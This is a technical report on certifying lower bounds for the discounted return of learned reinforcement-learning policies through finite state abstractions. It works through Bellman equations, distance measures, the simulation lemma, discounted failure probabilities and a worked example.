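# Certifying the Discounted Return of Learned Policies through Finite Abstractions of Continuous State Spaces

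## Policies, discounted return and finite models

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated car or a robot arm, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every situation the agent can be in. In most current work, a neural network computes this rule.

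Test runs give an estimate of how well a trained policy will perform, but people who rely on it may want a proven lower bound. A common measure of performance is the discounted return, the sum of rewards along a run, with each reward weighted slightly less than the one before. When positions, speeds and angles vary continuously, the environment has infinitely many states, and in general nobody can compute the expected return exactly. One remedy is a finite abstraction. The analyst groups the states into finitely many cells, builds a small model whose states are the cells, computes the expected return in that model, and bounds how far it can be from the true expected return.

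According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), most methods for verifying learned policies use some kind of abstraction. The most mature tools check one decision at a time, for example whether any sensor reading near a given one would make the network drive forward into an obstacle. These checks need no model of the environment, but they do not establish what happens over many steps. A return accumulates over a whole run, so a certificate for it has to cover the policy and the environment together.

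### The value of a policy

The standard description of an environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s.

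Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain. Averaging over the policy's actions gives one reward and one set of transition probabilities per state:

r(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) R(s, a)

P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

Fixing the policy π leaves a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state at random with fixed probabilities and here gives a reward at each state. If the policy brakes in some state with probability 0.7 for a reward of 1 and accelerates with probability 0.3 for a reward of −1, the chain's reward in that state is the average, 0.4. From here on, r and P without an action refer to this chain's rewards and transition probabilities, which both depend on π.

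The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent, and one fifty steps away for about half a per cent. The value V(s) is the expected discounted return of a run that starts in s. Splitting off the first reward gives an equation for it, because everything after the first step is again a discounted return, only from the next state and multiplied once by γ:

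V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′), or in short V = r + γPV.

This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. Suppose there are N states. Then V is a list of N unknown numbers, r is a list of N known ones, P is an N-by-N table, and the equation is a system of N linear equations. *Linking PageRank, Time Reversal, and Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives its unique solution in two forms:

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

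where I is the identity matrix. The series is the definition of value over again, since Pᵗr lists the expected reward t steps after each starting state.

Solving the system directly takes on the order of N³ operations, which *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a nightmare for large state spaces. The usual alternative starts from any guess for V, substitutes it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Each new error is an average of the old errors multiplied by γ, so the largest error shrinks by at least that factor on every pass. At γ = 0.9, a hundred passes reduce it to less than a thirty-thousandth of its starting size.

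On a continuous space, an integral over next states replaces the sum. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, treats this extension in a footnote as fundamentally equivalent, which holds in theory. For bounded rewards and γ below 1, the equation still has exactly one bounded solution, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes for the closely related function that gives the value of each action. But the solution is harder to compute, because the unknown is now a function with a separate value at every point of the space, and there is no finite table P to invert. Sometimes one can guess the function and check it by substitution. But when π is a neural network, r and P depend on the state through many layers of nonlinear operations, and there is no general recipe for evaluating the integral, let alone for solving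 the equation.

Results on a related problem suggest how hard this is. Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar (2015), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes*, study the probability that a process on a continuous space stays inside a safe region for a given number of steps. They note that an explicit solution may not exist and that the verification problem is undecidable even for simple dynamics, so no algorithm can settle every case. *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) makes an exception for processes with an analytical solution. These statements concern safety, and return is easier to approximate because discounting makes the distant future negligible. For control problems with discounted costs, the conclusion is only that computation has to approximate.

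### Cells and the finite model

Biçer, Kara and Yüksel (2025) set out the basic construction in *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning*. They minimise costs and leave the choice of action open, whereas the version below uses rewards and a fixed policy.

1. Divide the state space into finitely many cells that do not overlap and together cover everything.
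2. Let φ be the map that sends each state s to its cell φ(s).
3. Choose a weighting of the states inside each cell.
4. Set the model's reward r̂ for a cell to the weighted average of r over the cell, and its transition probability P̂ from one cell to another to the weighted average of the true probability of landing in that other cell.

The result is a finite Markov chain whose value V̂ is found by solving the linear system V̂ = r̂ + γP̂V̂. The abstraction is the finite model together with φ. V̂(φ(s)) approximates V(s) and is the same for all states in a cell.

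Two analysts who use the same cells but different weightings in step 3 get different models. An analyst who knows the dynamics can choose the weighting freely, but Biçer and colleagues stress that one who builds the model from recorded runs cannot, because the weights are then determined by how often the exploring policy visited each part of the cell.

Such a model is exact if all the states in a cell have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each cell. The averages in step 4 are then taken over identical numbers, and the model reproduces the value of every state. Real systems rarely meet this condition. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, says that discrete abstractions give strong guarantees but calls the assumption that one can faithfully model the environment this way "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". It also cites their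 size as a problem. Eight intervals per variable make 8 cells for one variable and 8⁶ = 262,144 for six (author's arithmetic). In many engineered systems, each variable depends on only a few others. Soudjani and colleagues use this to avoid storing the full transition table, which more than doubled the number of dimensions they could handle in their experiments. Since the model is rarely exact, its usefulness depends on how large its error is.

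### Measuring a wrong transition probability

The literature measures the difference between two probability distributions in two main ways, unlike the difference between two rewards, which is simply a number. Madras and Sezer (2010) define both measures in *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence*.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose that from some state the system moves to cell A with probability 0.6 and to cell B with probability 0.4, while the model assigns 0.5 to each. The probabilities of moving to A differ by 0.1, and no other event has a larger difference, so the total variation distance is 0.1.

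Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If A and B have midpoints 0.25 and 0.75, turning the true distribution into the modelled one means moving 0.1 of the probability a distance of 0.5, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Total variation distance and Wasserstein distance can differ widely. If a process is certain to land at 0.50 and its model has it landing at 0.51 for certain, the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because the event "the process lands exactly at 0.50" has probability 1 in one case and 0 in the other. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01. On unbounded spaces, the Wasserstein distance can be much larger than the total variation distance. In an example from Madras and Sezer, one distribution sits entirely at 0 and another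 places probability 1/n at the point n and the rest at 0. For n = 100, the total variation distance is 0.01 and the Wasserstein distance is 1. In a bounded space, the Wasserstein distance is at most the total variation distance times the largest distance between two points.

For finite models, the choice between the two measures often doesn't matter, because they coincide when every pair of different cells is assigned distance 1. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) use this fact throughout their work on learned abstractions in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*. With this distance, however, a small error that lands in the neighbouring cell counts as much as a jump across the whole space.

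### The form of a certificate

The value gap at a state s is the absolute difference between V(s) and V̂(φ(s)). If someone can prove that it is at most e, then

V(s) ≥ V̂(φ(s)) − e.

Every certificate of this kind is a lower bound of the form V̂ − e. The number V̂ comes from solving the finite model, which is routine. The number e comes from analyzing the errors in r̂ and P̂ and how discounting accumulates them, and nearly all of the research is about e. By itself V̂ guarantees nothing, however carefully the model is solved. Because e is subtracted, overestimating it leaves the certificate valid but weakens it, possibly until the bound is below the policy's worst possible return.

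Two questions divide the methods for obtaining such guarantees, and the answers decide what a given certificate is worth to a given user.

Methods differ in whether the analyst knows the dynamics or can only sample them. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume a formula for the next state after each action. This lets them reason about all the states in a region at once and compute a range that contains the true probability of each transition. Their guarantee is an upper bound on the probability of reaching a failure state within a fixed number of steps (their model has no rewards), and it is certain if the formula is correct. Delgrange and colleagues assume only that the agent can act in the environment and record what happens. They estimate the finite model's errors from those records, so their guarantee holds only with a stated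 probability, such as 95 or 99 per cent.

The methods also differ in which policy they certify. Bacci and Parker analyse the trained network itself. The sampling-based work instead certifies a distilled policy, a simpler one trained to imitate the original that chooses its action from the cell alone. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) state in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* that the formal guarantees apply to the distilled policy. This policy runs in the real environment. The map φ turns the current state into a cell, the distilled policy picks an action for that cell, and a further map turns this into an action that the environment accepts. But a user who certifies the distilled policy and then deploys the original network has no certificate for that network.

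Whether the dynamics are known and whether the original policy is kept are logically separate questions, but in these works the methods with known dynamics keep the original policy, while those that sample the dynamics use a distilled one. Keeping the original network in an unknown environment is harder than either. The sampling methods also still need work. In the research agenda *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) describes current estimators of abstraction error as conservative and often static, meaning that they assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space.

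### A running example

The following example has a known true value, so any bound can be compared with the gap it is meant to cover. The policy is fixed, so the system is a Markov chain. The state x is a number between 0 and 1, and the next state is x/2 or x/2 + 1/2, each with probability 1/2. The reward is x − 1/2, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9.

*Compressibility and Stochastic Stability of Monotone Markov Chain* (2024) uses this textbook chain as an example and notes that its long-run distribution is uniform on the interval. From any fixed start, the state after n steps can take only finitely many values, so its distribution never gets closer to uniform in total variation. It does get close quickly in Wasserstein distance. Ten steps from x = 0, the state is equally likely to be any of 1,024 evenly spaced points, and the distance to uniform is 1/2048. This distance and all the arithmetic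 below were calculated for this report.

**True value.** The average of x/2 and x/2 + 1/2 is x/2 + 1/4. Subtracting 1/2 gives the expected reward one step ahead, (x − 1/2)/2, which is half the present reward. Two steps ahead it is a quarter, and so on. With discounting, each term of the sum is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 times the one before:

V(x) = (x − 1/2)(1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …) = (x − 1/2)/0.55.

So V(0) = −0.909, V(1/2) = 0 and V(1) = 0.909. Substitution shows that this function satisfies the Bellman equation, which has only one bounded solution.

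We divide the interval into either two equal cells, [0, 1/2) and [1/2, 1], or eight cells of width 1/8. In both cases, a point on the boundary between two cells belongs to the upper one. We weight the states in each cell uniformly, which matches this chain's long-run distribution within the cell. The mean rewards are −1/4 and 1/4 for the two cells, and run from −7/16 to 7/16 in steps of 1/8 for the eight cells.

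**The transitions are exact.** Write x in binary as 0.b₁b₂b₃…. Halving x moves the digits one place to the right and puts a 0 in front, and adding 1/2 turns that 0 into a 1. Each step of the chain therefore inserts one random digit at the front. With eight cells, the first three digits of x determine its cell. The first three digits of the next state are the new random digit followed by b₁ and b₂. All states in a cell share b₁ and b₂, so they have the same two possible next cells, each with probability 1/2. With two cells, only the first digit matters, and each step draws it at random. The one exception is the endpoint x = 1, from which the chain can move to exactly 1/2, a boundary point, but no run that starts elsewhere reaches x = 1. Apart from that endpoint, P̂ has no error, and the model approximates only the reward.

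**Two cells.** The equations for the lower and upper cell are

V̂(low) = −0.25 + 0.45 V̂(low) + 0.45 V̂(high)

V̂(high) = 0.25 + 0.45 V̂(low) + 0.45 V̂(high).

Adding the two equations shows that the sum of the two values equals 0.9 times itself, so the sum is zero. The bracketed terms therefore cancel, leaving V̂(low) = −0.25 and V̂(high) = 0.25.

**Eight cells.** Number them from 1 at the bottom to 8 at the top and start in cell 1, with reward −7/16. One step later the model is in cell 1 or cell 5, with rewards −7/16 and 1/16 and hence an average of −3/16. After two steps it is in cell 1, 3, 5 or 7, and the average is −1/16. After three steps all eight cells are equally likely and the average is zero, as it is from then on. The discounted sum is

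V̂ = −0.4375 − 0.9 × 0.1875 − 0.81 × 0.0625 = −0.657.

| Expected reward | True chain from x = 0 | Eight cells, from the lowest | Two cells, from the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | −1/2 | −7/16 | −1/4 |
| After 1 step | −1/4 | −3/16 | 0 |
| After 2 steps | −1/8 | −1/16 | 0 |
| After 3 steps | −1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted total | −0.909 | −0.657 | −0.250 |

The largest value gap is 0.659 with two cells and 0.252 with eight, and both occur at x = 0. A valid certificate for the eight-cell model is therefore V(x) ≥ V̂(φ(x)) − 0.253 for every x. At x = 0 it gives a lower bound of −0.910, just below the true value V(0).

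In the lowest of the eight cells, V̂ is −0.657, which is higher than every true value in the cell rather than close to their average. The true values run from −0.909 to −0.682. From anywhere in that cell, the real chain moves to the lower half of its next cell, where rewards are below the mean, whereas the model uses that next cell's mean reward. This error is at most 1/16 per step, but it recurs at later steps with the same sign and accumulates to a gap at x = 0 four times as large as the error in any single reward.

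## What a guarantee on discounted return says

A certificate of the form V(s) ≥ V̂(φ(s)) − e gives a lower bound on the discounted return averaged over all possible runs, and later rewards in each run contribute little to that return. Anyone relying on the certificate needs to know how far into a run rewards still matter and how much bad behaviour a high bound allows, both of which depend heavily on γ.

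### Discounting as a random end

Suppose that every reward keeps its full value, but after each one the run stops with probability 1 − γ. These random stops are independent of the policy and the dynamics, and leave both unchanged. The agent collects the reward at step t only if the run survives t draws, which happens with probability γᵗ. The expected total reward is therefore the sum of γᵗ times the expected reward at step t, which is V(s).

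In stochastic games, random stopping came before discounting. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953 on the condition that play ends with probability 1, as *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* recounts. Gimbert and Zielonka, in *Perfect Information Stochastic Priority Games*, call the equivalence of stopping and discounted games a "well-known folklore fact" and extend it to stopping probabilities that vary from state to state. They add states that a run can never leave, multiply every original transition probability by the discount factor, and send the remaining probability to one of the new states. In their games the player receives only the reward at the state where play stops. With a constant γ, the expected payoff is therefore (1 − γ)V, a weighted average of the rewards along the run, on the same scale as a single reward.

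The effective horizon is the average number of rewards that the agent collects before the random end, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. A controller that acts fifty times a second takes 100 steps in about two seconds. (These and later worked numbers are the author's arithmetic unless a source is named.) The effective horizon is an average, so some runs last longer. At γ = 0.99, half of all runs end within 69 steps, but 37 per cent last more than 100, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366.

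### Cutting off the tail

If no reward is larger than r_max in absolute value, the rewards from step H onward contribute at most

γᴴ r_max + γᴴ⁺¹ r_max + … = γᴴ r_max/(1 − γ).

In their 2021 work, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez scale all rewards to lie between −1/2 and 1/2, so r_max is 0.5. With γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 0.5/0.01 = 50 in absolute value, and the tail after H steps is at most 50 × 0.99ᴴ. This bound falls to 1 when 0.99ᴴ = 0.02, which gives H = ln 50/(−ln 0.99) = 3.912/0.01005 ≈ 389.2. Kept to whole steps, H must therefore be at least 390, almost four effective horizons. Reducing the bound by each further factor of ten takes about 229 more steps, so a bound of 0.1 requires 619 steps in total.

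Any method that can handle a fixed number of steps therefore also gives a guarantee for the infinite run. Suppose a verifier proves that the expected discounted reward over the first H steps is at least L. Then

V(s) ≥ L − γᴴ r_max/(1 − γ).

If rewards are never negative, the tail can only help, and V(s) ≥ L holds without any correction.

The tail bound assumes the worst possible reward at every step from H onward, which can be far too pessimistic. In the running example, with γ = 0.9 and the start at x = 0, the bound after ten steps is 0.9¹⁰ × 5 = 1.74. The expected reward from this start halves at every step, so the true tail is 0.45¹⁰ × 0.909, or about 0.0003.

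Without discounting, there may be no tail bound to use. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) considers the probability that a process visits a region infinitely often and finds that this problem has no useful bounded-horizon counterpart, because the visits may continue or stop after any finite number of steps.

### When value iteration may stop

The same tail appears in the computation of V̂. The repeated-substitution method from the previous section is a form of value iteration, which in general also chooses the best action at each pass. If it starts from zero, k passes give the model's expected discounted reward over the first k steps, so the error is the expected discounted reward from all later steps. At γ = 0.99 and r_max = 0.5, 390 passes leave an error of at most 1 in any model.

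Most models allow an earlier stop. Let δ be the largest change in any state's value during the latest pass. The next pass changes no value by more than γδ, the one after that by no more than γ²δ, and so on. All the changes still to come add up to at most

γδ + γ²δ + … = γδ/(1 − γ),

which bounds the remaining error. *Bounding Fixed Points of Set-Based Bellman Operator and Nash Equilibria* (2020) gives the usual textbook form of the rule, for the harder problem of choosing the cheapest action. If the change is below ε(1 − γ)/(2γ), the latest values are within ε/2 of the solution.

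At γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99. Stopping once no value changes by more than 0.001 can therefore leave an error of up to 0.099, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires changes no larger than about 0.0001. In the eight-cell model of the running example, however, three passes give the exact solution because the expected reward is zero from the third step on. A fourth pass changes nothing, so the stopping rule then gives an error bound of zero, while the general tail bound after four passes is still 0.9⁴ × 4.375 = 2.87.

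*Value iteration with stopping criterion* (2026) analyses a stricter stopping rule, in which the permitted change shrinks exponentially with the number of passes. The proof that the algorithm eventually satisfies this rule needs an extra condition on the discount factor.

Both the solver's remaining error and the abstraction error have to go into e. More passes can make the solver's error arbitrarily small, but they don't change the abstraction error.

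The rule depends on discounting, and *Bounding Fixed Points of Set-Based Bellman Operator and Nash Equilibria* notes that objectives such as reaching a target need different rules. For example, a state might lead to the target with probability one in a million at each step and otherwise stay put. Without discounting, value iteration from zero raises the state's value by one millionth on the first pass and by slightly less on every later pass. Because the changes are so small, the computation looks finished at a value near 0, even though the true probability of eventually reaching the target is 1.

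### Discounted reachability and plain probability

People who care about safety usually ask for the probability of failure. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines reachability as the probability that a policy reaches a set of target states within k steps, or at any time if k is infinite, and avoidance as one minus that probability. If the targets are failure states, reachability is the probability of failure.

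Discounted reachability is the expected value of γ^τ, where τ is the time at which a run first reaches the target, and runs that never reach it count as zero. Equivalently, if each run is stopped at random with probability 1 − γ at every step, it is the probability that the run reaches the target before being stopped. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) interprets a discount factor this way, as an independent random stopping time.

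Delgrange and colleagues show that the discounted probability of reaching a target is also a discounted return. The run stays in place once it reaches the target, and the reward is 1 − γ at every step there and zero everywhere else. A run that arrives at time τ then has return γ^τ(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = γ^τ. A method that certifies discounted return can therefore also certify the discounted probability of failure.

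As γ approaches 1, discounted reachability approaches the plain probability of ever reaching the target, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves. At the values of γ that people use in training, the two can be far apart. Let d be the discounted failure value. Every run that fails by step k contributes at least γᵏ to the expectation, so

probability of failure by step k ≤ d/γᵏ.

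In the 2023 work, Delgrange and colleagues report discounted failure values of a few per cent for several of their distilled policies at γ = 0.99. For d = 0.03, the inequality gives the following.

| Step k | Weight of a failure at step k | Largest possible failure probability by step k |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.082 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.224 |
| 349 | 0.030 | 1 |

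A failure at step 200 counts for 0.134, so a discounted value of 0.03 is compatible with a failure probability of about 0.22 within 200 steps. By step 349 the bound is vacuous, because a policy that fails at that step in every run has a discounted failure value of 0.03.

These are worst cases, in which all the failures happen at the last step of the window. If the risk is instead the same at every step, a discounted value of 0.03 corresponds to a risk of about 0.00031 per step and a 6 per cent probability of failure within 200 steps. Such a policy still fails eventually with probability 1. The discounted value alone cannot distinguish it from a policy that fails at the first step in 3 per cent of runs and never fails otherwise. A user who needs a plain probability should fix the number of steps k that matter and divide the discounted value by γᵏ, or verify the plain probability directly.

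Converting a bound on failure probability into a bound on discounted value is just as lossy. Bacci and Parker's method bounds the undiscounted probability p of failure within H steps. Each later failure counts for at most γᴴ⁺¹, so the discounted value is at most p + (1 − p)γᴴ⁺¹. With p = 0.01, H = 200 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.14, and nearly all of it comes from failures after step 200, which the verifier does not cover.

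### Good averages and rare disasters

A policy's value is its mean return, which is a poor guide to individual runs. If rewards again lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the best possible return is 50 and the worst is −50. Suppose a policy earns 0.5 at every step in 99 per cent of runs, but in the other 1 per cent it crashes at once and earns −0.5 forever. Its value is still 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 50 = 49.

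A strong certificate does put some limit on this. Because no return exceeds 50, Markov's inequality gives

probability that the return is 0 or less ≤ (50 − V)/50.

A certified value of 49 limits such runs to 2 per cent, but a value of 40, which would still look respectable, allows up to 20 per cent.

Late disasters are harder to rule out. Suppose a policy earns 0.5 at every step until step 390, then always crashes and earns −0.5 per step from there on. Its value is 50 − 100 × 0.99³⁹⁰ = 48.0, so a policy can satisfy a certificate of V ≥ 48 and still crash in every run.

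*The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same complaint, that the expected discounted sum "reveals little about the distribution itself". It shows how to compute the probability that the discounted sum exceeds a threshold in a finite Markov chain. The algorithm lists all paths of n steps and adds up the discounted rewards along each one. If a path's sum is above or below the threshold by more than the tail bound γⁿ r_max/(1 − γ), later rewards cannot move it to the other side. The other paths remain undecided, and the algorithm increases n until their total probability is small enough. This might never happen if some runs hit the threshold exactly, so the algorithm first computes the probability of an exact hit and subtracts it.

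Running this on a finite model would show how often the model's return is disastrous, but e could not be used to extend that result to the real system. A bound on the gap between two means does not bound the gap between two distributions, so a tail probability needs its own error analysis.

### The reward as written

The certificate also applies to the reward function as written, in that function's units. If a delivery robot's reward counts speed but not scraped walls, a robot that scrapes walls at high speed has a high value, and its certificate can be perfectly tight. If the analyst rescales rewards from the range −100 to 100 to the range −1/2 to 1/2, a value gap of 1 in the scaled problem is a gap of 200 in the original one.

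Delgrange and colleagues partly address the problem of omitted events by attaching labels such as "unsafe" to states, separately from the reward, though someone still has to write the labels. They require φ to preserve the labels, so no cell mixes safe and unsafe states, and they can then check discounted failure alongside return. The certificate also doesn't bound the quantity people usually use to judge a policy. The 2023 experiments by Delgrange and colleagues, for example, use undiscounted return over an episode to test whether a distilled policy performs as well as the original.

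### Why certify return at all

Most verification work concerns properties other than discounted return. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists guarantees of safety (such as avoiding collisions), robustness to noise or attack, and reachability (such as completing a task). Its main table compares tools by whether they handle robustness, handle safety, or can enumerate the inputs that lead to unsafe actions, but has no column for return. The survey includes the reward function and discount factor in its definition of a Markov decision process and does not use them again.

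Only three entries in that table cover more than one step. Two rely on safety certificates from control theory, and the third bounds the probability of satisfying a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for properties of whole runs. The survey's own benchmarks test policies against sensor noise without simulating what happens next. The table omits the learned abstractions of Delgrange and colleagues, which do bound return, so a reader who came to the field through this survey would hardly learn that anyone certifies return.

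There is a decent case for certifying return despite the weaknesses above. One reason is that certifying return checks whether a policy does what it was trained to do, since Delgrange and colleagues describe maximising the expected discounted return as the typical goal of a reinforcement-learning agent. A safety certificate would not reveal that a policy is useless, because a policy can avoid every collision by standing still.

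Discounting also keeps the total error bounded over an infinite run, because errors in the distant future have almost no weight. By contrast, Marzari and colleagues report that methods which track all the states a system could reach become more conservative as the horizon grows, and they list infinite-horizon behaviour among the open challenges.

Discounted values are also robust to small errors in the model, which matters a great deal for finite models because they are nearly always slightly wrong. *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2003) points out that an arbitrarily small change in a model can flip the answer to a yes-or-no specification. It proves that discounted properties change continuously, so for any tolerance on the answer there is a tolerance on the model's probabilities that guarantees it. Suppose a system never fails in the model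 but fails with probability one in a million at each step in reality. The probability of eventual failure is 0 in the model and 1 in reality. At γ = 0.99, the discounted failure value is 0 in the model and about 0.0001 in reality.

Giving less weight to later events suits some applications better than others. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar argue in *Discounting the future in systems theory* that a possible bug in the far future is less troubling than one today. This is persuasive for software that somebody will patch next month, but much less so for a vehicle, where a crash in the tenth minute is as bad as one in the first. If missions really do end at random, after about 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, the discounted value is the quantity the user wants. Otherwise, γ is usually a setting that somebody chose because training went well with it.

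The verifier can raise the discount factor. At γ = 0.999, a failure at step 200 counts for 0.82 instead of 0.134, and a discounted failure value of 0.03 means that the probability of failure within 200 steps is at most 3.7 per cent. However, the computation then takes longer, with 6,212 steps instead of 390 for a tail of 1, and the errors of the finite model can accumulate over an effective horizon of 1,000 steps.

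## How one-step model errors add up under discounting

In a single step, a finite model can assign the wrong reward to the current state or the wrong probabilities to the next cell. A certificate must account for the combined effect of these errors on the whole discounted return, including runs in which the real system and the model have drifted into different cells. The standard result for this is the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh on efficient exploration, where an agent has to know how far to trust a model built from limited data.

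### The worst-case bound

Let D(s) = V(s) − V̂(φ(s)) be the signed gap at s, which is negative when the model is too optimistic. Let P(c | s) be the true probability that the next state falls in cell c. Subtracting the model's Bellman equation from the true one gives

D(s) = r(s) − r̂(φ(s)) + γ E[V(s′)] − γ Σ P̂(c | φ(s)) V̂(c),

where E averages over the true next state s′ and the sum runs over cells c. Now add and subtract γ E[V̂(φ(s′))], which equals γ Σ P(c | s) V̂(c). The terms regroup into

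D(s) = δ(s) + γ E[D(s′)], with

δ(s) = r(s) − r̂(φ(s)) + γ Σ [P(c | s) − P̂(c | φ(s))] V̂(c).

The one-step error δ(s) is the error V̂ would have at s if the real system ran for one step and the model were exactly right from then on.

Let e_R be the largest reward error over all states and e_P the largest total variation distance between the true and modelled next-cell distributions. The reward part of δ(s) is at most e_R in absolute value. For the transition part, the differences P(c | s) − P̂(c | φ(s)) sum to zero, so subtracting the smallest value of V̂ from every V̂(c) leaves the sum unchanged. The shifted values lie between 0 and span(V̂), the largest value of V̂ minus the smallest. The positive differences add up to the total variation distance, and the negative ones can only lower the sum. The sum is therefore at most e_P · span(V̂), and exchanging the two distributions gives the same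 limit on the other side:

|δ(s)| ≤ e_R + γ · e_P · span(V̂).

Let G be the largest value gap over all states, which is finite because the rewards are bounded. The recursion for D implies G ≤ e_R + γ · e_P · span(V̂) + γG, and solving for G gives the worst-case bound:

G ≤ (e_R + γ · e_P · span(V̂)) / (1 − γ).

Many papers measure transition errors by the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance, so their bounds have an extra factor of 1/2. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the lemma in that form, with the largest possible value V_max in place of the span. The span is the better choice because adding 100 to every reward raises V_max but changes neither the span nor the gap. It also requires no extra computation, since the analyst solves the finite model anyway and can read the span off the solution.

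### Transition errors and the horizon

Suppose the rewards lie in a range of length 1. The best cell can then be worth at most 1/(1 − γ) more than the worst, and with that span the bound becomes

e_R/(1 − γ) + γ · e_P/(1 − γ)².

The bound on the gap includes the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) as a factor once for reward errors and twice for transition errors. Each reward error changes a single reward by the size of the error, while a transition error puts the model in the wrong cell, which can affect every later reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.001 contributes at most 0.1 to the gap, and a transition error of 0.001 can contribute up to 9.9.

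*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) uses a version of the formula to decide when its algorithm has enough data on a transition to treat it as known. This version has an extra factor of 2 because it compares two policies, and the model's estimate of each may be wrong. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of 1 on returns that range from 0 to 100, it requires the absolute errors in each row of transition probabilities to sum to no more than about 0.00005, even if the rewards are known exactly.

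The square is necessary, as the following example shows. The real system stays forever in a state with reward 1/2. The model has the right rewards, but in each step it moves with probability 0.001 to an absorbing state, one that it never leaves, where the reward is −1/2. Adding 1/2 to all rewards makes them 1 and 0 without changing the gap between the two values. The real value is then 1/(1 − γ), and the model's is 1/(1 − 0.999γ), because the model's expected reward shrinks by a factor of 0.999 per step in addition to the discount γ.

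| γ | True value gap | Bound with the largest possible span | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.089 | 0.090 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.01 | 9.90 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 499.7 | 999 | 1,000 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the horizon tenfold and the gap about a hundredfold. The next tenfold increase, to γ = 0.999, multiplies the gap by only 55 because the gap has then reached half its maximum possible size. At that γ, a run is about as likely to leak at any step as to end through the random termination that discounting represents, so the leak halves the shifted value.

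If the analyst uses the actual span of V̂ instead of the largest possible one, the bound equals the true gap in all three rows. This holds because the model leaks and the real system does not. The reverse case is more dangerous because the model is too optimistic. The gap has the same size, but the model's two states now differ in value by the full 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is the one in the third column. At γ = 0.999, the value is 500 in the model and 0.25 in the real system. Subtracting the bound of 999 from the model's value gives a certified lower limit of −499, which is only 1 above the worst possible value.

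Lobel and Parr explain where the excess comes from. The recursion behind the worst-case bound lets the model misplace a further e_P of the probability at every step, so that after enough steps it has misplaced more than all of it. They track the overlap between the two distributions instead. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − e_P of the overlap, so at least (1 − e_P)ᵗ remains after t steps. On the overlapping part the rewards differ by at most e_R, and elsewhere they differ by at most 1. Summing over all steps with discounting gives

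G ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e_R)/(1 − γ(1 − e_P)).

Lobel and Parr prove this for two models with the same states, but the argument extends to cells. As long as the real state lies in the model's current cell, one can draw the next real state and the next model cell together so that the state again lies in the cell with probability at least 1 − e_P. In the leaking example the formula gives 499.7 at γ = 0.999, whichever of the two systems leaks. No better bound in terms of e_R, e_P and γ alone is possible, because a pair of two-state systems like the one above attains this one exactly. For small errors the formula reduces to the older one.

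Given this tightness, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) looks for improvements in model training rather than in the analysis of the gap. Another option is to use more information about the system than the two largest errors, most obviously how quickly the effect of its starting state fades.

### Systems that forget where they started

The leak does so much damage because nothing ever returns from the absorbing state. In many systems, a bad state costs something for a while and then stops mattering. Suppose that the next-cell distributions from any two cells of the model overlap by at least ρ. The difference in value between two cells is then at most the difference in their rewards plus γ(1 − ρ) times the span, so with rewards in a range of length 1

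span(V̂) ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − ρ)) ≤ 1/ρ.

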